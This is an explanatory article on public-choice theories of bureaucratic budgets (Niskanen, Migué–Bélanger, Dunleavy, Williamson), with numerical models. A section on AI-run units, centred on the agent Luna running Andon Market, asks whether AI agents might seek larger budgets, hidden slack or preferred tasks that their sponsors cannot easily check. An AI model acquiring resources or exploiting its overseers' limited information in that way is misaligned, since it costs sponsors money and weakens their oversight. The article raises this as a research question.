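# Discretionary Budgets and Bureau-Shaping: Alternatives to the Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat, and What They Predict for AI-Run Units

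## What officials might want from a budget

Budget maximization, the pursuit of a discretionary budget, and bureau-shaping are three theories of what senior officials want from the money their agencies receive. All three come from public choice, the branch of economics and political science that assumes officials and politicians pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. The American economist William Niskanen started the argument in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), where he complained that economists had no theory of the maximizing bureaucrat. They designed organizations and information systems for officials they assumed already wanted efficiency, and did not ask when an official's own aims would lead there. Niskanen proposed that officials try to enlarge their agency's total budget, and his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, made the idea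 famous. Within a few years other economists, and then Niskanen himself, had shifted attention to the discretionary budget, the part left over once the work is paid for. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy later rejected both versions. His bureau-shaping theory holds that senior officials care most about the kind of work they do, and will give up money and staff to do more of the work they like.

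### Bureaus and sponsors

Niskanen defines a bureau as a nonprofit organization that is funded mainly by a grant or appropriation, and in which nobody may legally take any of the difference between revenue and cost as personal income. Sandler quotes this definition from the 1971 book in *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, a review of Niskanen's collected work. The ban on taking the difference is important to the theory because it limits how officials can benefit from savings. A shopkeeper who finds a cheaper supplier keeps the saving, but the head of a bureau who does the same can benefit only in other ways, such as a larger staff, a better office or an easier job.

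The sponsor is whoever grants the budget and receives the output. For a government department this is usually a legislature, and for a smaller agency it may be a ministry. Niskanen's example of a pure bureau was the US Department of Defense. He noted that many institutions, such as the Post Office, most colleges and most hospitals, are mixed because they sell some of their output by the unit and receive a budget for much of the rest.

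A sponsor buys a program from a bureau, paying a single sum for a promised year of work, because it cannot pay for the output by the unit. A city can pay for street sweeping by the kilometre, but a legislature cannot buy national defence that way, because nobody can count units of it or observe a market price. In a 1971 article for the Tax Foundation, Niskanen wrote that governments have no objective valuation of their output and no measure of profit. Gill's 1995 survey, *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, takes an example from a later model of the same relationship. Members of Congress can easily learn what a tank should cost, but they cannot easily learn how much security one more tank provides, so they depend on the Defense Department's own experts for that.

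This form of purchase gives the bureau surprising power. Suppose a sponsor values ten safety inspections at 100 in total, and each costs 7 to carry out. If the sponsor could buy inspections at 7 apiece, it would spend 70 and come out 30 ahead. If the bureau instead offers ten inspections for 100 or none at all, the sponsor loses nothing by accepting, but the bureau captures the whole gain of 30. Niskanen credited this insight to the economist Gordon Tullock and compared the bureau to a monopolist who can offer the market an all-or-nothing choice.

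The offer works only if the sponsor does not know that 70 would have been enough, which is usually the case. Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, describes the bureau's advantage as knowing what its inputs cost and how much output it can produce from them. A legislature oversees many agencies and has little time for any one of them, while the people inside an agency spend their careers learning how its work gets done. Even they may not know the lowest possible cost. Niskanen argued that a bureau with money to spare has no reason to find out its minimum cost or to reveal it.

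Critics have rightly objected to this picture of a helpless sponsor from the start. Real sponsors examine budget proposals, compare agencies with one another, set up watchdogs and sometimes pay two bureaus to do the same job. Wyckoff lists these devices and adds that each takes time or money, so the sponsor will stop monitoring well before it has caught everything. Miller and Moe's 1983 bargaining model allowed for the ways a legislature might organize itself and oversee its agencies. In that model, a budget-maximizing bureau did not necessarily produce too much, and the legislature's own choices did more to determine how far government grew than the bureau's desire for a larger budget. In Gill's account of the model, a legislature that knows the cost per unit can name a price and let the agency decide how much to supply at that price, so the agency can no longer make an all-or-nothing offer.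 The outcome therefore depends on what the sponsor can see and how it buys, as well as on what officials want.

### A grant of 100 for work that costs 70

Most of the argument depends on four terms, which we can define with one hypothetical unit. Its sponsor grants it 100 for a year's work that it could do to the agreed standard for 70.

The total budget is the 100. The minimum cost is the 70, the least anyone could spend to produce that output. The discretionary budget, which some writers call the discretionary surplus, is the difference, here 30. Slack means the resources that the unit holds or uses beyond the minimum cost, in any form. If the unit spends 15 of its 30 on staff it does not need and 5 on overpaying a supplier, and keeps 10 in reserve, all 30 is slack. An idle machine bought with an earlier year's grant is also slack, although it is not part of this year's discretionary budget.

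Minimum cost is hard to measure. Public accounts show the total budget, but nobody publishes the least that the work could have cost, so an outsider has to estimate it from similar organizations or from a detailed study of how the work gets done. Any claim about the size of a discretionary budget depends on that estimate.

### Three hypotheses

Budget maximization is the hypothesis that officials seek the largest total budget the sponsor will grant. Niskanen argued that they do so because the things an official might value, including salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage and ease of managing the bureau, all rise with the total budget. He thought the assumption would work even for officials who mainly wanted to do good, since changing things takes money. In the 1968 paper he offered little evidence for this beyond the remark that the most distinguished public servants of recent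 years had greatly increased their bureaus' budgets.

The discretionary-budget hypothesis holds that officials seek the largest gap between what the sponsor grants and what the work must cost. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, makes the case with two imaginary officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, a secretary and the rent. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. Friedman ends by asking whether anyone else had proposed the same correction, and several economists had done so decades earlier. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger published a version in 1974, and Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, adopted the view that officials pursue the discretionary budget. The older view, that officials maximize their total budget, could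 still hold if a larger budget brings a higher rank or a better next job, because Abe might then be better off than Bernie. Whether it brings those rewards differs from one civil service to another.

Bureau-shaping is the hypothesis that senior officials try to change their agency's tasks, structure and outside relations so that they can do the work they prefer. According to the summary of Dunleavy's view in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000), the work they most prefer is advising ministers on policy. An official with this preference may welcome a smaller agency. One way to shrink it is hiving-off, which means moving a function, with its staff and budget, into a separate body.

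These three aims lead officials to different choices, although they can sound like the same self-interest. Suppose the head of the unit with a grant of 100 can carry on as now, persuade the sponsor to fund a much larger program, or move the routine work to a new body and keep the work of advising the sponsor.

| Course of action | Total budget | Minimum cost | Discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|---|
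| Carry on as now | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Take on a larger program | 150 | 145 | 5 |
| Move routine work to a new body | 40 | 30 | 10 |

A budget maximizer takes the larger program because its total, 150, is the largest available. An official who wants a discretionary budget makes no change and keeps the 30. A bureau-shaper gives up more than half the budget and prefers this to either of the other options, because he spends his days on the work he likes.

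### Why the difference matters

Each choice leaves the sponsor with a different problem. With the larger program, the problem is too much output, which economists call allocative inefficiency, and the remedy is to buy less. If the sponsor values the present program at exactly 100 and the larger one at 150, the expansion adds 50 in value and 75 in cost. An auditor looking for waste would still find almost none, because only 5 of the 150 is surplus. Niskanen pointed out in 1968 that a bureau whose budget just covers its minimum cost has no waste for an analyst to find, yet produces more than it should.

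If the head carries on as now, the amount of work may be sensible, but the sponsor pays 100 for work that could be done for 70. Economists call this kind of waste X-inefficiency. The sponsor could detect it by using auditors, comparing the unit with similar ones or bringing in a rival supplier. A budget cut alone is a poor remedy because, if the sponsor reduces the grant to 90 and still cannot see the unit's costs, the head can offer a smaller program with a minimum cost of 60 and keep the same surplus of 30.

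Hiving-off is the hardest of the three for a sponsor to judge because it looks like restraint. The unit's budget has fallen from 100 to 40, but the sponsor still pays 100 in total, because the other 60 has moved to the new body with the routine work. The other 40 of minimum cost has moved there too. A cap on the unit's budget would not discourage the move and might speed it up. The move isn't always a failure, since a separate body that does one routine thing may do it well. The sponsor has to look at the work that moved and ask whether it belongs in the new body and who will be accountable if it goes wrong.

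Budget-maximizing and surplus-seeking can produce some of the same symptoms. Niskanen's original model included a case in which a budget-maximizing bureau pads its costs to use up its money because the sponsor has no use for more output. Overpriced work alone is therefore weak evidence that officials wanted a surplus. Knowing what they gave up to get it helps more.

### Units run by AI

All of this theory is about human officials, but by 2026 some organizations had begun to put AI agents in a comparable position. An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that can write text and also take actions such as sending email or paying an invoice. An AI-run unit is a part of an organization in which such agents make the day-to-day decisions, including what resources to request.

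An AI agent named Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and told Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna got $100,000 to spend, a company payment card and internet access, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice from the shop's second week, describes orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved beforehand. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to the people it calls the Board. Luna also asks for new capabilities when it needs them, and in this it starts to resemble the head of a bureau.

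How much Luna decides is open to dispute. In the post, Luna claims full responsibility for the results, but an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and people who have been in the shop describe it as less independent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who says he feels almost as if he runs the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to look up the attendance policy it had written and forgotten. Stan reports that humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

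The shop is also an impure bureau, since it sells candles and books to customers, but sales do not keep it going. According to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot, the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September 2026, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Andon Labs opened the shop as a live experiment in how autonomous AI systems behave, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, so part of what the sponsor gets for its money is knowledge, which is also not sold by the unit.

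Government offices and AI-run units both need money, but an AI-run unit also needs compute, the processor time on which models run. It often pays for this in tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. Companies now have to ration tokens. Stan (2026), in *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled*, reports that Uber, Microsoft and Priceline were struggling with runaway bills, and that the Linux Foundation was setting up a body to bring discipline to AI spending. Metering shows the sponsor what the unit spends but not the minimum cost of the work, because a bill for a million tokens doesn't show whether a hundred thousand would have been enough.

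Credentials, the passwords, keys and payment cards that let an agent into other systems, matter as much as money. Luna works through a bank account, email, a phone line and security cameras, and would be helpless without them. Other agents are also a resource. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that a lead agent at Andon Labs' businesses directs others that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics. A lead agent, which divides up a task and assembles the results, is called an orchestrator, and the agents it creates or directs are called subagents. Subagents give the head of an AI-run unit something like a staff to which it can send routine work.

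The official's motive is missing. Niskanen's list began with salary and perquisites, and Dunleavy's officials enjoy advising ministers. Luna draws no salary, and nobody has shown that it prefers choosing books to chasing deliveries. An agent's goals have to come from its training, its instructions and its reward structure, the rule that links what the unit does to what the AI running it gains. Will an AI-run unit with a task, a grant and a sponsor who cannot easily check the cost press for a larger total budget, a wider margin above what the work requires, or different tasks?

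## Managers who prefer certain kinds of spending, 1963–1964

The idea that officials want a surplus more than a large budget came from a theory of private companies. The economist Oliver Williamson set out the theory in his doctoral thesis, a 1963 article, *Managerial Discretion and Business Behavior*, and a 1964 book, *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior*. In his theory, managers run a firm they don't own. They have to earn the owners an acceptable profit, but beyond that they can spend some of the firm's money on things they like.

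### Owners who do not run the firm

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means asked whether it was justified to assume that those who controlled a modern corporation would run it for its shareholders. Williamson, in *Microanalytic Business History*, recalls that his thesis took their question seriously. He assumed that managers were often in effective control and that they maximized their own utility, meaning how well their preferences were satisfied. Profit was only one contributor to that utility.

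Williamson wrote the thesis at Carnegie. It grew out of a Ford Foundation project there on the behavioral theory of the firm, according to *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (Augier 2009). Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March, the school's leading figures, thought economists took too little account of the limits on what people can know and attend to. Williamson shared their interest in what goes on inside firms but kept the orthodox assumption of maximizing. His managers calculate as carefully as any profit maximizer but want something different, so economists can work out how they would respond to a tax or a boom.

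Managers must still earn a minimum profit, paid out as dividends, to satisfy shareholders and the financial market, and they risk losing their jobs if they don't (Koutsoyiannis, 1975, *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*). Any after-tax profit above this minimum is discretionary profit. Managers value it because it lets them pursue their own projects and gives them a reputation for success.

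Managers also value some of the firm's spending for its own sake, which Williamson called expense preference. Gropper and Oswald (1996), in *Regulation, deregulation and managerial behaviour*, one of many later studies of banks, describe it as a liking for larger staffs, higher salaries and benefits, and other perquisites. A large staff gives a manager status and makes it easier to promote people. Emoluments, in Williamson's usage, are perquisites such as a generous expense account or a grand office, which the firm pays for as a cost. Textbook lists of what managers value vary. INFLIBNET's *Organizational Goals-III*, a course text, replaces discretionary profit with discretionary investment, which is spending on projects of the manager's choice beyond what the firm needs to survive.

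### The staff model

Consider a manager who cares about staff and discretionary profit and takes no perquisites. Let *X* be the firm's output and *S* its spending on staff, which includes administrators and salespeople. Revenue, *R*, depends on both, because salespeople help to sell the output. Production cost, *C*, depends on output alone. Profit before tax is therefore

π = *R* − *C* − *S*.

The government takes a share *t* of this profit and perhaps a fixed sum *T* as well, and the owners insist on a minimum of π₀ after tax. Discretionary profit is the remainder:

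*D* = (1 − *t*)π − *T* − π₀.

The manager chooses *X* and *S* to make utility, *U*(*S*, *D*), as large as possible, and *D* cannot fall below zero.

The manager cares about output only because it affects profit. So for any given staff size, he expands output until the last unit adds as much to revenue as to cost, as a profit maximizer with the same staff would.

Staff is different because it affects utility in two ways. Another dollar of staff gives the manager some satisfaction directly, written *U*ₛ. It also earns the firm some extra revenue, *R*ₛ, and costs a dollar, so discretionary profit changes by (1 − *t*)(*R*ₛ − 1). If *U*ᴅ is the value the manager puts on another dollar of discretionary profit, he stops hiring when the two effects cancel:

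*U*ₛ + *U*ᴅ(1 − *t*)(*R*ₛ − 1) = 0.

Rearranging gives

*R*ₛ = 1 − *U*ₛ / [(1 − *t*)*U*ᴅ].

A profit maximizer gets no direct satisfaction from staff, so *U*ₛ is zero and he stops hiring when the last dollar spent on staff brings in a dollar. For Williamson's manager, the fraction on the right is positive, so *R*ₛ is below 1 and he keeps hiring until the last dollar spent on staff brings in less than a dollar. *Williamsons Model* (Mujoo, 2020) shows the same result on a graph. As staff spending grows, discretionary profit rises to a peak and then declines. The manager's preferred point is past the peak, where he gives up some profit for a larger staff.

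### An example with numbers

Suppose a firm that spends *S* million dollars on staff earns 20√*S* million after production costs if it chooses the best level of output. There are no taxes, and the owners want a profit of at least $72 million. Profit in millions is 20√*S* − *S*, which reaches its maximum of $100 million when the firm spends $100 million on staff.

If the manager's utility is instead *S* × *D*, he wants some of both, and his best choice is to spend 144 on staff. The margin is then 240 and profit is 96, which is 24 above the owners' minimum. The last dollar spent on staff brings in about 83 cents. Spending only 100 on staff would raise his discretionary profit to 28 but lower his utility from 3,456 to 2,800.

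The extra 44 spent on staff costs the owners only 4, because those employees bring in another 40 of margin. Much of their work is useful, but the firm buys too much of it for the price. In this respect the manager is partly like Niskanen's budget maximizer, who supplies more than the sponsor should want to buy.

The table compares this manager with a profit maximizer when conditions change. Amounts are in millions of dollars, rounded, and profit is before tax.

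| Conditions | Profit maximizer's staff | Profit | Williamson manager's staff | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 144 | 96 |
| Demand raises the margin by 10% | 121 | 121 | 194 | 113 |
| Demand lowers the margin by 10% | 81 | 81 | 97 | 80 |
| Fixed tax of 16 | 100 | 100 | 121 | 99 |
| Profits tax of 20% | 100 | 100 | 118 | 99 |
| Profits tax of 20%, proceeds refunded as a fixed sum | 100 | 100 | 151 | 95 |

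The profit maximizer and Williamson's manager both hire when demand rises, because staff then bring in more money. Williamson's manager hires faster because the boom also lifts profit further above the owners' minimum, and he spends part of that extra profit on staff he likes having. In a slump he has less to spare, so he cuts staff by about a third in the example, while the profit maximizer cuts by about a fifth.

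A fixed, or lump-sum, tax separates the theories more clearly. A profit maximizer keeps the same staff, because that staff still gives the highest profit. Williamson's manager has less to spare, so he gives up some staff and some discretionary profit. The staff cut raises profit before tax from 96 to 99. A rent increase would have the same effect on his hiring. The prediction requires only the mild assumption that a manager with less to spare wants less of both staff and discretionary profit.

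A profits tax has two opposing effects on the manager's staff spending. The firm deducts staff costs before tax, so under a 20% tax another dollar of staff takes only 80 cents from after-tax profit, which makes staff cheaper for him. However, the tax also leaves him poorer, since the owners still expect their 72. In the example the second effect is larger, and staff falls to 118. If the government refunded the proceeds as a fixed sum, he would be almost as well off as before, and the lower price of staff would lead him to raise it to 151. With other preferences, staff could rise even without the refund. A profit maximizer wouldn't change staff, because the plan that yields the most before a proportional tax also yields the most after it. The profits tax is therefore a fairly weak test of Williamson's theory, since either a rise or a fall in staff would fit.

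### Perquisites instead of staff

In the emoluments version, the manager values perquisites, *M*, rather than staff for its own sake. He takes them out of profit, so discretionary profit, *D*, becomes (1 − *t*)(π − *M*) − *T* − π₀. Since he wants the largest possible sum to divide between perquisites and discretionary profit, he runs the firm exactly as a profit maximizer would. In the example, he employs a staff of 100 and earns 100 before perquisites. After the owners' 72, 28 remains. If his utility is *M* × *D*, he takes 14 in perquisites and leaves 14 as discretionary profit.

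A fixed tax of 16 would cut the manager's perquisites from 14 to 6 without changing output or staff. A rise in demand increases all three. A profits tax also leaves output and staff unchanged, but it makes perquisites cheaper relative to after-tax profit while leaving him less to spend.

Baker regards the influence of expense preferences on price and output as the essence of Williamson's theory. Baker considers this a more radical claim than saying that managers maximize profit and then divert some of it. The radical claim holds in the staff model, where excess staff changes how much the firm produces and sells. In the emoluments model, managers only divert profit, so an investigator might find their perquisites only in the expense accounts.

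### Williamson's evidence

Williamson first tested the theory on top executives' pay. He used regressions to estimate how pay varied with the firm's administrative and selling expenses, his stand-in for staff, and with three measures of how sheltered the managers were: how far a few firms dominated the industry, how hard it was for new firms to enter, and what share of board seats management held. Pay tended to be higher where staff spending was higher and where managers were more sheltered.

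The link with staff spending is weak support for the theory, since large firms have large staffs and also pay their executives more, even when those executives serve the owners faithfully. The measures of shelter are more useful because they are closer to the cause Williamson had in mind. *The Ownership Income of Management*, a study of executive pay, lists him with Berle and Means among the writers who thought a top executive could protect his annual pay from the market test the firm must face. But a sheltered firm may also earn more and share the gains with its managers, and a regression of this kind cannot rule that out.

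He also made field studies of firms that cut their costs sharply when profits fell. The staff model predicts deep cuts in a downturn, but as the table shows, a profit maximizer would also make some cuts. To tell which model fits, an observer needs to know whether the staff who were cut had been worth their cost before the slump. Cyert and March offered another explanation, that firms let slack build up unplanned in good years and search for savings only when results disappoint. The cuts alone do not show whether a manager chose the extra staff or merely tolerated it. Marris (1998), in *Managerial Theories of the Firm*, calls the 1964 book the classic account of expense preference and its empirical support important. That seems fair for the claim that such firms had slack, but the evidence is less persuasive about why they had it.

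### Could competition or a takeover remove the discretion?

If competition is severe enough, a firm that earns less than the maximum profit will eventually lose its capital or its customers, so the owners' minimum equals the highest profit the firm can make. In the example, the minimum rises from 72 to 100, and the manager has to choose a staff of 100, whatever he would have liked. An economist who wants to know how a whole competitive industry will respond to a tariff can therefore ignore managers' tastes.

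Williamson could accept this, since his theory was about firms with slack. His later account says that product-market competition was arguably weak where one firm dominated an industry or a few large firms shared it. Most of the large corporations that worried Berle and Means faced little competition for customers.

The capital market might still restrain managers. If they waste money, the share price should fall until an outsider buys the company and replaces them. Williamson thought this check had numerous limitations, and the example suggests one. A buyer who cut staff from 144 to 100 would raise profit from 96 to 100, an increase of about 4%, and would lose money if he paid shareholders a larger premium than that. Such a large excess of staff reduces profit so little because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. A takeover works better against the manager with 14 in perquisites,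 since ending them would raise the profit the owners see from 86 to 100. Bebchuk and Fried (2003), who cite Williamson's book on empire building, note that managers may also make themselves difficult to remove.

### The head office as a check

Williamson later found a reason to give discretion less weight. The business historian Alfred Chandler described in *Strategy and Structure* how large American companies had reorganized. In the older, unitary form, a company had separate departments for functions such as production and sales. As the company grew, top managers could no longer handle all the decisions that reached them, and department heads pursued their own goals at the company's expense. Du Pont and Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, developed a multidivisional form. Each division managed a product, brand or region and was usually responsible for its own profit. A general office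 with its own financial and advisory staff monitored the divisions and decided where to invest.

Williamson compares such a company to a miniature capital market. The general office can move cash from a poor division to a better one, and it can inspect a division more closely than shareholders can inspect a company. The general office's executives have no department of their own to defend. A holding company also has separate divisions but lacks a strong general office, so it gets little of this benefit. In the numerical example, a general office that learned enough to demand 88 instead of 72 would reduce the division's staff from 144 to 121 and raise its profit to 99. The office would not need to know the exact minimum cost of the division's work, provided it could enforce a demanding target.

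*Managerial Discretion, Organization Form, and the Multi-division Hypothesis* (Williamson 1971) gave the argument its name. Williamson admits he was slow to accept it because it undermined so much of his research agenda, but he came to put less emphasis on the kind of discretion found in unitary firms. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) still treats managerial discretion and organization form together, though by then his main subject was transaction costs, the costs of planning, adapting and monitoring work under different arrangements.

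Chandler's history explains how a head office could restrain the managers below it, but the head office also needs restraint, because its executives may like large staffs too and still answer to the same scattered shareholders. The head office's control also depends on being able to compare the divisions' profits. Government bureaus have no profits to compare, which became a difficulty when economists applied Williamson's model of the manager to the public sector.

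## From the total budget to the discretionary budget, 1971–1975

Williamson's model of the manager came to be applied to the public sector through a debate about the budget-maximizing bureaucrat in Niskanen's (1971) *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. Critics soon noticed that the book's model made strange predictions about waste, and by 1975 Niskanen had replaced it with one in which officials have reason to want both output and a discretionary budget.

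### The 1971 model

Imagine a city bureau that repairs bridges for its sponsor, the city council. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. If the bureau repairs *Q* bridges in a year, the most the council would pay for the whole year's work is

*B* = *aQ* − *bQ*².

The minimum cost of the work is

*C* = *cQ* + *dQ*².

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive numbers. The council values the first repair at roughly *a* and each later one at less, because the worst bridges are repaired first. The first repair costs roughly *c* and each later one costs more, perhaps because the bureau has to pay overtime. The head of the bureau knows both formulas, while the council knows only what the work is worth to it. He can therefore offer a year's program for the full amount the council would pay, as long as that covers the program's cost.

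A budget maximizer stops at the smaller of two outputs. The first is *Q* = *a*/2*b*, where the council's valuation peaks because one more repair would be worth nothing to it. The second is *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*), where costs equal the budget. Beyond that point, the bureau could not pay for what it had promised.

Let *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 20 and *d* = 1. The council's valuation would peak at 50 repairs, but total cost equals the valuation at 40, so the head offers 40. The budget and the minimum cost are then both 2,400. The council would have done best with 20 repairs, which are worth 1,600 to it and cost 800. The other 20 add 800 in value and 1,600 in cost, which cancels the gain from the first 20. The fortieth repair is worth 21 and costs 99.

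Now suppose that costs rise more slowly, with *d* = 0.25. They would not equal the budget until 64 repairs, but the council has no use for more than 50. The head offers 50 and gets 2,500 for work that he could do for 1,625. The other 875 is wasted, because he cannot take it home, and if he handed it back, the council would learn that it had paid too much.

In his 1968 paper, Niskanen used the distinction between budget-constrained and demand-constrained bureaus to explain why bureaus try to cut costs yet plainly waste huge amounts, which had puzzled Tullock. A new bureau, or one whose costs have gone up, is budget-constrained and needs every saving to pay for more output. An older bureau, or one with fast-growing demand, is demand-constrained and has no use for savings. A department with several programs, such as Defense, could economize on one and inflate the costs of another.

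### Thompson's objection

The economist Earl Thompson, who reviewed the book in 1973, thought this split was a defect. According to Niskanen's 1975 article, Thompson pointed out that the model's bureaus are efficient as long as the sponsor would value a little more output, and wasteful only when it would not. In the example, the bureau that repairs 40 bridges wastes nothing, while the one that repairs 50 wastes more than a third of its budget, even though the same person could be running both.

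The problem is the motive the model assumes. The head of the first bureau gives up every comfort to pay for one more repair, even one worth 21 that costs 99. If repairs become cheaper, he ends up with a surplus of 875 that he never wanted. A real official who enjoyed a large staff or an easy schedule would want them in both cases, and would accept fewer repairs to get them. Niskanen agreed that the prediction did not fit what people, himself included, believed about bureaucrats. In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) recalls that the assumption had bothered him even while he was writing the book, because he had seen widespread waste in government.

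Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger offered a solution in their 1974 paper, *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion*. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, describe the paper as applying the literature on managers' discretionary profit, which includes Williamson's theory, to Niskanen's bureau. Migué and Bélanger assume that an official values both the bureau's output and its discretionary budget. An official who cared only about output would produce too much of it at minimum cost, while one who cared only about the discretionary budget would produce the right amount and charge the sponsor the most it would pay. Most officials value both, so the budget is always too large and the output usually is too.

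Conybeare (1984) explains in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that officials can enjoy the surplus only by turning it into costs, because the sponsor would probably claim any money the accounts showed as unspent. The recorded cost of the work then includes part of the officials' own reward.

Niskanen had published a comment on Migué and Bélanger's paper, and in a 1975 footnote he apologized for having underrated the paper. He still thought it was incomplete, because they assumed that the official wanted output and a discretionary budget but did not derive those wants from what the official gains by holding the job.

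### Deriving the official's aims from his rewards

Niskanen filled this gap in the 1975 article. His official gets two things from his post. One is income, *Y*, measured as the present value of what the post will earn him. The other is perquisites, *P*, which include leisure, comfortable surroundings and other people's respect. His utility is

*U* = *Y*ᵐ*P*ⁿ,

where *m* and *n* show how much he cares about each. The official has no direct liking for output, a large budget or efficiency. They matter to him only through the reward structure, which the sponsor sets. Both income and perquisites depend on the bureau's output and its discretionary budget:

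*Y* = *Q*ᵉ(*B* − *C*)ᶠ and *P* = *Q*ᵍ(*B* − *C*)ʰ.

These formulas leave out constant multipliers, which do not affect his choice. Substituting them into the utility function gives

*U* = *Q*ᵝ(*B* − *C*)ᵞ,

where β = *me* + *ng* and γ = *mf* + *nh*. So β measures how much the official gains from output, and γ how much he gains from the discretionary budget.

A bureau differs most from a private firm in the exponent *f*. In a firm, *f* is high because a manager's income depends heavily on the surplus. In a bureau it is low, because a surplus can raise an official's income only by helping him win promotion to a better-paid post. The other three exponents tend to be higher in a bureau. For example, an official who cares equally about income and perquisites might have *m* = *n* = 1. If his income depends only on output (*e* = 1, *f* = 0) and his perquisites depend equally on output and the discretionary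 budget (*g* = *h* = 1), then β is 2 and γ is 1.

The discretionary budget also depends on output. Subtracting *C* from *B* gives *Q*[(*a* − *c*) − (*b* + *d*)*Q*], so the official's utility is

*U* = *Q*ᵝ⁺ᵞ[(*a* − *c*) − (*b* + *d*)*Q*]ᵞ.

As *Q* rises, the first factor grows and the bracket shrinks. At the best output, the proportional gain from the one equals the proportional loss from the other:

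(β + γ)/*Q* = γ(*b* + *d*)/[(*a* − *c*) − (*b* + *d*)*Q*].

Solving for *Q* gives the output the official prefers:

*Q*\* = [(β + γ)/(β + 2γ)] × (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*).

The second fraction is the output at which costs equal the budget, 40 repairs in the original example. The first fraction is the share of that output the official produces. If he gains nothing from output, β is zero and he produces half of it, 20 repairs, which is the best number for the council. If he gains nothing from the discretionary budget, γ is zero and he produces all 40. The official with β = 2γ produces three-quarters of it.

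| What the official gains from | Repairs | Budget | Minimum cost | Discretionary budget | Net loss on excess repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary budget only (β = 0) | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Both (β = 2γ) | 30 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 600 | 200 |
| Output only (γ = 0) | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |

All three officials charge the council everything the program is worth to it, so the council gets none of the 800 it could have gained. The surplus-seeker keeps the 800 as slack, the official who gains only from output spends it on repairs that are worth less than they cost, and the mixed official splits it between the two. The average price of a repair is 80 under the surplus-seeker, 70 under the mixed official and 60 under the official who gains only from output. A council that judged them by price alone would think worst of the surplus-seeker, although he is the only one who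 repairs the right number of bridges.

This model removes the oddity that Thompson found. In it, an official who gains anything from the discretionary budget wastes money whether repairs are cheap or expensive, and he gives up some output to do so.

Niskanen wrote that the case of γ = 0 was his earlier model. That is true when costs limit output, but not when the sponsor's demand does. With *d* = 0.25, the budget maximizer of 1971 stops at 50 repairs, while the 1975 formula with γ = 0 gives 64. At 64 the budget would be only 2,304, less than the 2,500 available at 50, and the official would spend all of it on repairs. He accepts the smaller budget because he is maximizing output.

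### Can a sponsor change the rewards?

Although the sponsor sets the reward structure, adjusting β and γ would not give the council in the example any of the 800. It would change only the form of the loss. If the council makes output count for more, it gets less slack but more unnecessary repairs. If it makes the discretionary budget count for more, the number of repairs falls toward 20, but the bureau keeps more of the money.

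The council could recover the money only by rewarding the official for asking for less. In 1968 Niskanen suggested that, for a given set of outputs, the salaries of the top 5 percent of a bureau's staff should fall as its budget rose. He noted that this would require more precise measures of output than governments had. Without them, an official could raise his pay by cutting the budget and letting the work deteriorate.

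The council could also reward a subordinate for revealing what the work really costs. Niskanen thought this rarely happened. He suggested that the head of a bureau can protect most of the slack by using part of it to give perquisites to the people who know enough to expose him. Anyone who revealed the real cost would then risk a comfortable position for a small chance of higher pay.

Officials also differ in what they want from a job. The rewards of a bureau probably attract people who care more about perquisites than the managers of firms do. Niskanen thought a sponsor that understood a particular official's preferences could design rewards to suit him. To do this, the sponsor would have to know the official as well as the work.

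### How much monitoring is worth paying for?

Besides the usual checks, a sponsor can buy information from a bureau's junior staff. Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1975 that the sponsor will keep paying for more monitoring until any further monitoring would cost as much as it recovers.

Suppose the bridge bureau is holding a surplus of 800. The council's return on auditing starts at 80 a day and falls steadily to zero after 20 days, and each day costs 20. The council should stop after 15 days, when the return has fallen to 20. By then it has recovered 750 and spent 300, for a net gain of 450. The council has lost 350 of the original 800, of which 300 went to auditors and 50 stayed with the bureau.

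Breton and Wintrobe expected sponsors to find excess output easier to control than waste. A council can count bridges, but it cannot easily tell whether four workers could have done the work of a crew of six. So most of the loss should take the form of waste. This gives some support to the discretionary-budget theory even for officials who would rather expand, since they may settle for an easier life if they cannot add output unnoticed. Conybeare objects that Breton and Wintrobe's account no longer predicts a definite output, because the limit on the bureau now comes from outside the model.

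Niskanen accepted the general idea but asked who would do the monitoring. In the US Congress, committees do this, and members usually get the committee seats they ask for. They ask for those that matter most to their districts, so members from farm districts tend to oversee farm programs. These members value extra output more than Congress as a whole does, so they have less reason to stop it. But they have the usual reasons to dislike waste, because it does nothing for their voters. Niskanen concluded that such a committee would support the bureau's extra output but not its inefficiency, unless the bureau spent part of its surplus on overpriced suppliers in the members' districts.

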